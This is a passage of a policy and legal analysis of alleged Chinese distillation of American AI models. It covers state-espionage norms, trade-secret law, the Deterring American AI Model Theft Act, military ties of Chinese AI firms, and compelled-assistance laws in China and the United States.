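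Subsidies make the classification harder. Suppose a Chinese city gives an AI company discounted computing power in 2025, learns in April 2026 that the company trains on copied answers, and renews the arrangement in June. The city now knows about the copying and supports the company, but it may not be knowingly supporting the copying itself. If every grant to a company known to break the rules counted, most governments would be supporting a good deal of lawbreaking. But training on copied answers takes a lot of computing power, so the city's help may go directly into the copying. It would be sensible to read the norm as covering support that officials knew would be used for copying. On that reading, the renewal could break the norm, while a grant for an unrelated product would not.

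The test in international law is stricter. Under articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001, a private group's conduct counts as the state's own if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice had already applied a demanding version of this test in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the court held that the rebels' abuses were not American acts, because the United States had not controlled the operations in which they occurred. The court did hold the United States responsible for arming and training the rebels.

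The norm works more like the second half of that judgment. A government that knowingly pays for theft breaks its promise by paying, so nobody has to show that it controlled the thief. The norm therefore covers more cases than the attribution test, at least as written. International law also has a separate duty for governments that knowingly let people use their territory to violate other states' rights. Applying that duty here would be a stretch, since the direct victims are companies and the conduct mostly violates their terms of use.

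How far the norm reaches in practice depends on the word "knowingly". Elsa Kania, a researcher on China's military and technology, argued in *Careful what you wish for* (2018), an article for the Australian research institute ASPI, that this condition may have encouraged more plausible deniability in Chinese hacking after 2015. She found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that obviously broke the agreement's terms, and thought its ambiguities had made violations difficult to demonstrate. She had in mind skilled hacking groups that a state might use indirectly. Deniability is even easier with distillation, because a company that wants to catch up will copy without orders, and a ministry that finances it can avoid knowledge by not asking where the company's training data comes from.

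American criminal courts treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as though they knew it. The governments that adopted the norm could read "knowingly" the same way, but the text does not require it. The G20 version omits the word, which leaves a ministry less room to claim it did not know.

### Theft, breach of contract or common practice

People disagree about whether this copying is theft. The copier never obtains the weights, and the developer still has everything it had before and has collected fees for many of the answers. Distillation is also common practice in AI. Companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, OpenAI offers tools for it, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation techniques to develop its open model Olmo 3.

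The alleged campaigns differ in that the developers had forbidden them. Breaking terms of use is normally a breach of contract, which companies sue over without calling it espionage. The false accounts are more serious. American trade secret law allows people to take apart a product they have bought to see how it works, but it counts misrepresentation as an improper way of getting a secret.

A court would still have to find that the copied material was a trade secret. Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether model outputs taken on this scale qualify, and says that charges of unauthorized computer access may fit better. The model's answers are hardly confidential, since anyone can buy them. The intermediate reasoning behind them is a stronger candidate because many American developers hide it. The agencies allege that Chinese companies extracted this reasoning too.

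The number of queries could also support a claim of theft. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a bot had collected millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anybody could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court held that taking enough of them could amount to stealing the secret database they came from. By the same reasoning, 16 million exchanges might take something that no single answer reveals. The analogy is imperfect because a model, unlike a database, is not a collection of the answers it gives. The copier gets a model that imitates the original in some respects, and according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), even Kratsios accepted that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals.

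Chinese officials argue that distillation is common practice. China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry also said many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai had made a similar case in May.

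In a briefer response, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that the ministry did not address the allegations against particular companies. As far as is publicly known, the six companies had not rebutted them either.

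Under international law, a state can become responsible for private conduct by adopting it as its own. Iran did so in 1979, when its leaders endorsed the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran. Governments routinely defend their companies abroad, and the commerce ministry's reply falls well short of adoption. The ministry defended distillation in general and opposed punishing the companies, but it did not defend false accounts or endorse any particular campaign.

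The charge of a double standard has some merit. American developers trained their models on material from the internet, often in ways that may have broken websites' terms of service, and copyright owners are suing them over it. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's disclosure by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that American courts can hold American developers to account. It also rests the case for government action on security alone, whether or not the developers are commercially innocent. That may be a good strategy for winning sanctions, but it gives up the principle behind the norm, that companies should not lose their secrets to state-backed competitors.

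### The House bill on model theft

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar tried to settle the question of theft by definition when they introduced H.R. 8283 on April 15, 2026. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The copier must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials or broken terms that forbid such training. Any one of these is enough, so the bill does not require a trade secret or government support for the copier.

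Its most useful provision for the norm would require the State Department to determine, within 180 days, which foreign entities carry out such attacks, and to identify any government bodies in China, Russia and other designated countries that have given them "material assistance". That evidence could justify accusing a government of encouraging the attacks rather than only knowing about them, or show that the stronger accusation is unwarranted. The US government would also publish a list of attackers, and officials would vote on whether to restrict exports to companies they identified after the first assessment. The president could freeze attackers' property but would not have to.

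Critics object to letting private contracts decide who faces federal sanctions, because terms of service differ between companies and can change at any time (Ho [何], 2026, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*). They would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would have the government publish a summary of the evidence against everyone on the list. Otherwise the list might rest on what AI companies report about their competitors. This worry is fair, since nearly all the public evidence before September 2026 came from the companies that said they were victims.

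The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 unanimously on April 22. In May, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). Just Security thought Congress might attach it to the annual defense bill. By mid-October, the full House and a Senate committee had passed their own versions of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). H.R. 8283 does not appear to have become law, and on November 15 Hansen was still urging the government to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). A separate bipartisan bill from October would have NIST, the government's standards institute, write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would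 develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

### Cheaper products as a security threat

American officials describe what the copiers gain in commercial terms. Kratsios warned in NSTM-4 that foreign companies could release products that seem comparable on selected tests "at a fraction of the cost", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The three agencies cited shorter development times and lower training costs. DeepSeek and Alibaba allegedly copied skills that include legal work, creative writing and customer service. A sponsor of the October bill complained that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

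The same people call distillation a threat to national security. Kratsios objected that copiers can strip out a model's safeguards, and Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called the campaigns "a serious national security threat". The sponsors of H.R. 8283 put both complaints in one sentence of the bill, which lists national security and foreign policy before intellectual property and the competitiveness of American companies. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness before the House committee on competition with China, also combined the two, describing Chinese companies as drawn by "promises of fortune" and emboldened by a Communist Party that wants to overtake the United States.

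These descriptions can all be true, because the harm to the victim's country and the copier's motive are separate matters. To accuse China of breaking its 2015 promise, though, the United States would need to show that officials knowingly helped companies take confidential information in order to win customers. The passages about price and market share help show the aim of winning customers. The security language does not, and a Chinese diplomat could cite it in China's defense, since states have never promised to leave each other's security assets alone.

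## What the military ties of Chinese AI companies show about who receives a stolen model

Just Security argues on security grounds for acting against distillation, because the copied abilities could flow from Chinese companies into military and intelligence systems. A stronger claim would be that the Chinese military in effect has any model that a Chinese company steals. If so, hardly any such theft could count as commercial espionage, because even a stolen model received by an online shop would in effect also go to the military.

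The usual argument for this claim starts from military-civil fusion, a Chinese policy meant to let the civilian economy and the armed forces use each other's technology, staff and facilities. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. Under the policy, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys from private suppliers, universities do research for it, and some military technology moves into civilian industry. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, studied nearly 3,000 of the PLA's AI-related contracts and, according to Just Security, found that the policy creates systematic pathways from commercial laboratories to military systems. But this does not show that a particular company uses those pathways.

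Evidence of military ties can mean that a company serves the military, that the military uses a model that anyone can download, or only that the state could demand the company's help.

### Ownership, investors and party committees

State investment is common in Chinese AI, but it is weak evidence of military work. In 2025, funds owned by Chinese cities invested in Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.AI, while DeepSeek grew out of its founder's hedge fund. A city may invest because it wants jobs, tax revenue and a famous company, and its shares do not entitle the military to a copy of any model the company has.

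Communist Party rules call for a party organization in any company with at least three party members. Most large Chinese companies therefore have one, as do many foreign companies' offices in China. A party committee can pass on officials' wishes and monitor managers, but companies with no military business, such as dairies, can have one too, so having one does not show that a company supplies the military. Minutes of a meeting about work for the army would be much better evidence, but companies do not publish them.

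Meetings with leaders are similarly weak evidence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Xi at a symposium with other private entrepreneurs in February 2025, which shows that Liang was in political favor. China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to support intelligence work, but this does not show that officials have invoked that duty.

### Procurement records and research papers

The military's own documents are better evidence because they concern actual or planned use. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study by Cheung and Lau (2025) for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization, cites procurement documents showing that the PLA is adopting DeepSeek's models. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, reports that a dozen PLA tenders filed in 2025 mentioned DeepSeek and only one mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Just Security refers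 to dozens of contracts for systems built on DeepSeek.

Even the higher count does not establish that DeepSeek works directly with the army. A tender is a buyer's request, and the winning bidder may be a software firm that has had no contact with DeepSeek. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, that firm can download a model, adapt it and sell the result to the army.

Some of the uses have little to do with combat. The General Hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command authorized a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 model to help doctors plan treatments, according to Outsource Accelerator. The 70-billion-parameter R1 that DeepSeek published in January 2025 was built on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. If the hospital's choice made DeepSeek a military supplier, it would presumably make Meta one too.

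In an example closer to combat, Asia Times reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, exhibited a military vehicle whose developer said it combined self-driving software from the company Landship with "DeepSeek's military-use large language models". The phrase could mean that DeepSeek had made a special version for the army, or it could be a marketing description of a public model that Landship had adapted. DeepSeek and Norinco did not respond to questions from Reuters, and Alibaba declined to comment on military use of Qwen, according to DroneXL.

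Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Their work shows what Chinese military researchers hope to do with such models. It reveals less about DeepSeek itself, because academics can download the model's weights and could have built the system without the company's help.

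A more serious case involves PLA Unit 61716, which is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan. CNAS reports that the unit has worked with a Chinese firm on an AI system powered by DeepSeek. If the report is right, a company did serve the military. But CNAS does not name the firm, and its wording suggests that a separate company built the system on DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek may have done no more than publish the weights.

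*An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, from the newsletter chinatechnosphere, describes DataExa, whose AI agents create military simulations and devise strategies for the PLA. If a company that openly did such work received a stolen model, investigators would have good reason to suspect a military purpose. They would have much less reason if the recipient mainly sold a chatbot to consumers and the PLA was one of many organizations that had downloaded its earlier models.

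Some powerful institutions in the PLA support using DeepSeek while others remain skeptical, according to the Jamestown Foundation. *Artificial Eyes*, a June 2025 report by the American security company Recorded Future, concludes that the PLA and the defense industry are probably giving priority to specialized models fine-tuned for intelligence work. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular task, is easiest for someone who holds the weights. The military might therefore value stolen weights more than ordinary access to the same model, but it would still need engineers to adapt them.

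### What open release can prove

Recorded Future also judges that the PLA and China's defense industry have very likely built intelligence tools on models from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience, an international research project, as well as from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. Military use of a model that is free to download proves little about the developer's purpose. Hardly anyone would conclude that Meta trained its models for Chinese intelligence, and the same caution should apply to the Chinese developers.

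Open release does, however, support one part of the American argument, that copied abilities reach the Chinese military. If a Chinese company copies abilities from an American model and publishes the result, the PLA can obtain them the same day without asking anyone. So can Taiwan's military, universities in Brazil and the company's own competitors, so the PLA's access cannot show whom the company intended to benefit.

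A company that wanted to help the army could also publish a model and then quietly send engineers to adapt it. American officials allege something similar about DeepSeek. According to Just Security, they have said that the company "has willingly provided and will likely continue to provide support" to Chinese military and intelligence operations. An unnamed official who made that claim to Reuters in June 2025 said the support went beyond open access to the models.

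This claim describes DeepSeek serving the military more directly than any other public claim about the company. If the claim is true, DeepSeek cannot be excused on the grounds that it releases its models openly. But the government has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether "support" means designing a weapon system, answering a technical question or something in between. Even if DeepSeek did support the PLA in 2025, that would not show that it copied American models to help the PLA, since a company with a military customer can also want civilian ones.

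The argument from open release is also much less relevant to stolen weights than to distillation. A company that stole a closed model would probably not publish it unchanged, because the owner could recognize it. If the PLA were found running such a model, it must have stolen a copy itself or got one from someone else, perhaps by force. Investigators could then ask who supplied the copy, when and on what terms, whereas with an openly released model there may be no supplier to look for.

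### American blacklists

The US government has formally linked several Chinese AI companies to the military. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which means exporters need a license to send the company American technology. The department said Zhipu's AI development advanced China's military modernization. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

To list a company, the department needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has been involved in, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in, activities contrary to American security or foreign policy. Zhipu's listing is an official accusation that it served the military, but the stated reason does not specify whether the company worked directly for the PLA.

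The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies" under section 1260H of a 2021 defense law. On June 8, 2026, it added Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the electric carmaker BYD, bringing the total to 188 entities, up from about 130 a year earlier, according to *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD* (Tang, 2026). Some members of Congress asked the Pentagon in December 2025 to list DeepSeek, but the company does not appear to be among the June additions.

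Despite the list's name, a company can apparently qualify for it without selling anything to the army. *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, explains that Congress widened the definition in December 2024 to include companies "affiliated with" the PLA or certain other state bodies, among them the industry ministry. Congress defined affiliation as a "close formal or informal association".

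The Pentagon listed Alibaba because of its alleged ties to two civilian bodies, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*. The Pentagon found Alibaba "indirectly affiliated with" the commission that manages state-owned companies. It also found that Alibaba was affiliated with the industry ministry, and said this made the company a contributor to the defense industry through military-civil fusion. On their face, these findings show a possible channel for state influence, but they don't show that Alibaba supplied a model or service to soldiers.

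Alibaba sued the US Defense Department on June 23. It says that it has an independent board, holds no military certification or license, and has no relationship with the commission. It argues that the ministry regulates every company operating in China, including American ones, and that "a regulator is not an affiliate" (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). It also says that it builds its technology for businesses, retail and logistics, not for military or intelligence work.

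On October 26, a federal judge in San Jose ordered the government to stop enforcing a rule that barred the Pentagon from doing business with companies that lobby for Alibaba, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklist­ing* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether Alibaba belongs on the US blacklist. The company remains on it while its case continues, according to *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026).

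The case of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug companies, shows how little evidence can support a listing. A state-owned aviation group's investment fund had put 5.32 percent of its own money into WuXi shares, but the Pentagon said that the fund held 5.32 percent of WuXi. By WuXi's calculation, the fund's stake was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001 percent of the company.

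The Pentagon also said that WuXi had conducted studies in partnership with universities under a defense agency and with a PLA hospital. But the table of drug study approvals it cited listed WuXi or its subsidiaries only as outside laboratories. Judge James Boasberg pointed out that the University of Michigan had a more direct role in one of the studies, and wrote that by the Pentagon's logic the university would be a Chinese military company.

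Boasberg blocked the listing in August, although courts are "extremely deferential" to the government on national security. In November the Pentagon removed WuXi from its list, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026). The Pentagon could list the company again on better grounds, because Boasberg had not decided whether WuXi ultimately met the definition.

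Errors in one listing do not show that the other listings are wrong. A different judge upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI in 2025, and DJI has appealed. But according to Boasberg's opinion, that judge read the law as requiring "some level of control, not just mere possession" of shares before a state body counts as an owner. White & Case's *Court upholds Department of Defense designation of DJI* presents the decision as evidence that such challenges are difficult but can be viable.

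The blacklists also leave out many companies that supply the PLA. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* reports that the vast majority of the newer civilian suppliers and research institutions were not under American sanctions. A Chinese AI company's absence from the lists is therefore poor evidence that its work is purely civilian.

Officials write these lists partly to influence how others treat the companies named. Boasberg noted that Congress created the Pentagon's list partly to warn others away from the companies on it. Just Security recommends considering DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax for the same list, partly because the label would make it harder for them to present themselves as purely commercial. If they were listed for that reason, citing the label as proof that they are not commercial would be circular.

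CXMT, the chipmaker that obtained Samsung's memory chip secrets in the Korean case, is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (Stan, 2026). The listing makes a military use for those secrets somewhat more plausible, but CXMT's memory chip business is enough to explain why it would want them.

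An American order to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems is even weaker evidence about military ties. EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026) reports that the order, dated July 24, 2026, cites a risk to sensitive information. The concern is that information might leak out of American agencies, which doesn't show whom DeepSeek supplies with its models.

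| Evidence | What it best supports | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| City investment in Zhipu | A possible channel for state influence | Investment terms that require military work |
| PLA tenders naming DeepSeek | Military use of a freely downloadable model | A contract with DeepSeek itself |
| DeepSeek in a military hospital | Military use of a freely downloadable model | DeepSeek engineers working at the hospital |
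| Unit 61716's system | A company serving the military with DeepSeek's model | The name of the company and any role for DeepSeek |
| American officials' claim about DeepSeek | DeepSeek serving the military, if the claim is true | Published details of the support |
| Zhipu on the Entity List | An accusation that Zhipu served the military, on a low standard of proof | A description of the work and its recipient |
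| Alibaba on the Pentagon's list | A possible channel for state influence | Evidence of a military product or service |

### Signs that a theft was for military use

None of this evidence concerns a particular theft. To show that someone stole a model for the PLA, investigators would need to connect the military to the decision to steal, for example by showing that an officer requested or paid for the theft.

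An earlier military request for software with the same abilities as the stolen model would also be evidence of a military purpose. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes PLA requests for systems that support targeting decisions, detect American ships and submarines, and counteract American space systems. If the PLA asked a company for a targeting system, and the company found its own model inadequate and stole a good enough one a month later, that purpose would be easy to infer even without a written order to steal.

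Events after the theft can also help show its purpose. If the company installs the stolen model on a closed military network within days and never puts it into a product, the speed suggests someone planned the delivery in advance. A PLA request two years later would reveal little about the purpose of the theft, just as Ding's later plans revealed little about why he had copied Google's files. Investigators would also want to know who adapted the model, who supplied the chips, and whether the engineers had been working on a military project before the theft.

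A military customer would not rule out a commercial purpose. If PLA officers asked a private contractor to steal a model only because they needed the software, their purpose was security, even though the contractor gained an advantage over its competitors. If they chose that contractor because they also wanted it to dominate the civilian market, the theft had both a security and a commercial purpose.

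## Laws that compel companies to help intelligence services in China and the United States

Some Chinese AI companies may work with the military, but that does not show what the others would do with a stolen model. A more sweeping argument needs no evidence about particular companies, because it relies on a law that binds them all, China's National Intelligence Law of 2017:

1. Chinese law obliges every company to support the state's intelligence work.
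2. The state can therefore obtain whatever a Chinese company steals.
3. Every theft by a Chinese company is therefore state espionage.

The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, argues that China's intelligence law compels Chinese citizens and companies to collect secrets, so the only prudent response is to treat all of them as potential spies. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Data Security Business Advisory* (2020) warns companies about Chinese laws that make firms "secretly cooperate" with the security services. When the Justice Department announced charges against the telecoms company Huawei in January 2019, FBI director Christopher Wray alleged no crime by the Communist Party. But he stressed that Chinese law obliges such companies to give the government access to their data, according to CNAS's *We Can't Tell if Chinese Firms Work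 for the Party* (2019).

### What the Chinese law requires

The central duty in China's National Intelligence Law is in Article 7, which requires organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" and to keep secret whatever they learn about that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies "demand that concerned organs, organizations, or citizens provide needed support, assistance, and cooperation" (translated in Tanner 2017, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*).

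Article 8 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires intelligence agencies to obey the law, respect human rights and protect "the legitimate rights and interests of individuals and organizations".

The May 2017 draft listed enterprises among those required to help, but the final text mentions only organizations and citizens. Tanner thought the lawmakers had softened the text, though he doubted that the change would benefit companies much. In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, Carlsson (2025) thinks the lawmakers deliberately chose a word that covers every kind of organization, including foreign companies' offices in China. On either view, a Chinese AI developer has to help the intelligence services.

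Articles 7 and 14 do not define "support". Article 16, which commentators quote less often, is more relevant to a stolen model. It lets intelligence officers with the right approval and papers enter restricted places, question people, and examine or take relevant files. Model weights are files, so officers who knew where a company kept them might not need its engineers' help.

The order comes from the intelligence agencies, which include the state security ministry, the police and the military. The law does not require a judge to approve it. Under Article 27, a company can complain that officers exceeded their powers, though Tanner suspects it may have to complain to the same agencies. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

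### A sweeping duty or a narrow one

Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese law enforcement, sees the 2017 law as a shift from defense to offense. An earlier counterespionage law mainly required people to help stop foreign spies, whereas the 2017 law requires them to help China's own. It does not define "intelligence", and Article 2 ties intelligence work to a concept of national security that includes the economy and society. The law does not give people a right to refuse or distinguish obstructing officers from merely failing to help them.

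Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that it was far from clear that lawmakers meant Article 7 to make people gather or share information. The article has no penalty of its own, and the penalties elsewhere in the law apply only to obstruction. Daum thinks the best guide to what "intelligence work" means is Article 11, which concerns foreign-backed activities that endanger China. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University likewise considers the law defensive and denies that Article 7 authorizes pre-emptive spying.

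If Daum is right about Article 11, a demand for a stolen chatbot would be hard to justify under the law, because the chatbot's weights contain no information about a foreign plot. On Tanner's reading, officers could say the model would serve China's economic development or help it prepare for cyberattacks.

But Daum also thinks the text matters less than people suppose, because a company would struggle to resist a direct request from security officials whatever the statute meant. Carlsson agrees that the law confirmed an existing practice, and attributes the pressure on companies to basic power relations and custom rather than to any statute. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* also describes the law as codifying what the agencies already did, but as adding significant new principles too.

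Both sides expect intelligence officers to get a copy of a stolen model from a company in Beijing if they want one badly enough, but they disagree about how much the statute has to do with it. If the pressure comes mainly from the Party's power, citing Article 7 adds little to the argument, which was about as strong in 2016, before the law existed.

Huawei made the strongest case for reading Chinese law narrowly. In 2018 it sent American regulators a 37-page opinion it had commissioned from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm. Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law lets officials demand a backdoor, a hidden way into a network, and that Chinese law protects companies' legitimate interests. It also argued that the intelligence law does not cover Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad.

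Yang (2019) reported in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* that other lawyers were unconvinced. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing firm, said Huawei "cannot refuse" to cooperate. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, called the question of territory a "red herring" because a company that refused the state would face consequences regardless of the law. Huawei also cited a review by the London firm Clifford Chance, but Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* noted that the review included a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

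The dispute over whether the duty applies outside China matters for thefts by employees abroad. *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, an article on The Strategist, a website of the Australian research institute ASPI, describes the duty as applying to Chinese citizens and companies "regardless of geographic boundaries". A Chinese citizen working as an engineer in California would then have the same duty as one in Shanghai. Carlsson adds that people outside China can be vulnerable through relatives or property there, so their citizenship may matter less in practice than their ties to the country.

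### The denials from Beijing

China gave its fullest official answer after the American vice president raised the law at a security conference in Munich. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on February 18, 2019* (2019), Geng accused American officials of reading Article 7 out of context and ignoring the limits on intelligence agencies. He added that the United States, Britain, France, Germany and others have similar laws.

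Geng also said that China "has not asked and will not ask" companies or individuals to hand over data stored in other countries by installing backdoors or breaking local laws. The following month, Premier Li Keqiang denied that Beijing tells its companies to spy abroad (PBS, *China's premier denies Beijing tells tech companies to spy*). The ministry repeated Geng's promise in January 2025 in response to European privacy complaints (Global Times, *China never requires firms, individuals to legally supply data gathered abroad*, 2025). Weeks later, when several countries restricted DeepSeek, the ministry said that China would never require companies to collect or store data illegally (MLex, *China denies data requests amid global restrictions on AI model DeepSeek*, 2025).

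These denials concern orders to take data from abroad or to handle it illegally. Even if they are true, they do not address what happens after a company has stolen a model for its own reasons and stored it on a server in China, which is what the argument is about. No official seems to have promised that intelligence officers would leave such a copy alone.

### How much evidence there is of actual use

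Lawyers told Yang that nobody had tested the intelligence law in this area. She found no public example of a company refusing such a request, except by leaving China. A partner at a Chinese firm, speaking anonymously, said that China "does not have such a litigation path". Zhong Lun replied that the lack of published precedent was normal because such cases are rare.

Chinese authorities do obtain data from companies. Yang describes such requests as routine and gives the example of Shi Tao, a journalist sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005 after Yahoo provided information about his emails. But that was 12 years before the intelligence law, and the authorities wanted to find a critic rather than acquire technology.

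There appears to be no public case of officers using the law to take a stolen trade secret from the company that stole it. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because Article 7 requires secrecy, and Cory (2026) told a US congressional commission on China that no transparency rule would reveal when the state gets access to data. Outsiders therefore cannot estimate how often the agencies use the power, and a claim that they always use it is no better supported than a claim that they never do.

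### American powers

Geng's claim that the United States has similar laws is partly right. Several American laws let officials compel companies to help them, but each covers only certain companies and certain kinds of help. None imposes a general duty like the one in Article 7.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires communications and cloud companies to give intelligence agencies the calls, emails and other messages of foreigners believed to be outside the United States. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence issue the orders. A special court approves the program's categories and procedures once a year, but it does not approve each target.

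A company can challenge an order before that court. Yahoo fought one under an earlier version of the program and lost in 2008, after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The public did not see most of the case file until 2014.

In 2024, Congress widened the law to require help from most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. The change reportedly followed a ruling that a data center company did not have to comply. A company that runs data centers for AI might therefore be covered.

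That version of the law was due to expire in April 2026. The authority lapsed on June 12, but collection has continued because the court had approved a one-year certification in March (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). Companies must comply until the certification runs out. In November, intelligence leaders asked Congress to restore the law. Two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, wanted to renew it before the new Congress met (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Supporters hoped to add it to the annual defense bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*), but lawmakers had not settled the matter by mid-November. Opponents want agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected material for Americans' messages.

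Section 702 could help an American agency read a Chinese AI developer's emails, and perhaps copy files the developer stored with an American cloud company. It is much less useful for taking a stolen model from an American company, because agencies are not allowed to use it to target Americans, including American companies.

National security letters are narrower. The FBI sends them to phone and internet companies, banks and credit agencies to obtain customer records, such as a subscriber's name or a list of calls, but not the content of calls or messages. No judge approves a letter in advance, and the FBI often forbids the recipient to mention it. Recipients can challenge the letters and their secrecy rules in court, and Tanner notes that corporations and foundations had filed many such suits.

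The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud companies to produce data they control, wherever they store it. Congress passed it after Microsoft refused to give the Justice Department data stored in Dublin and an appeals court agreed with the company. The act serves criminal investigations rather than intelligence work. Investigators usually need a judge's warrant to obtain the contents of messages, and a company can ask a court, on limited grounds, to cancel an order.

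The Defense Production Act covers nearly every industry, so it could apply to an AI developer more directly. The president, or officials acting for him, can make a company accept government orders for national defense and fill them before others. They can also demand information, as Biden did in his 2023 order on AI. A company that willfully refuses commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. No judge reviews the order first, although the company can sue.

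Even this law might not force an AI developer to hand over a model's weights. Under Commerce Department rules, a company may reject an order for something it does not supply. A developer that sells its model's answers but not the weights could rely on that exception, though no court appears to have decided whether that argument would succeed.

| Law | Who must help | What they must provide | Who gives the order | Review |
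|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (China) | Organizations and citizens | "Needed" support; officers may also examine files | Intelligence agencies | Complaints to the authorities, with no known lawsuits |
| Section 702 | Communications and cloud companies, and others with access to their equipment | Foreigners' communications | Attorney general and director of national intelligence | A special court approves the program and hears companies' challenges |
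| National security letters | Phone and internet companies, banks, credit agencies | Customer records | FBI | A court, if someone brings a challenge |
| CLOUD Act | Communications and cloud companies | Data they control, in any country | Criminal investigators, usually with a warrant | A court |
| Defense Production Act | Almost any company | Priority for defense orders, and information | The president or officials acting for him | A court, if the company sues |

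Ordinary criminal law may be the American government's easiest way to obtain a stolen model. If an employee of an American company took a competitor's weights home, the FBI could get a warrant and seize the computer that held them, much as it searched Ding's house. The government would then have a copy, and few people would call the theft American espionage.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

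In 2026 the US government came close to testing how far it can force an AI developer to serve the military. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The contract allowed many national security uses of Anthropic's Claude models but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court ruling.

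In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept such a term. The Pentagon reportedly threatened both to make Anthropic drop its restrictions by using the Defense Production Act and to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Amodei complained that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that it was a danger.

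Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have used the Defense Production Act.

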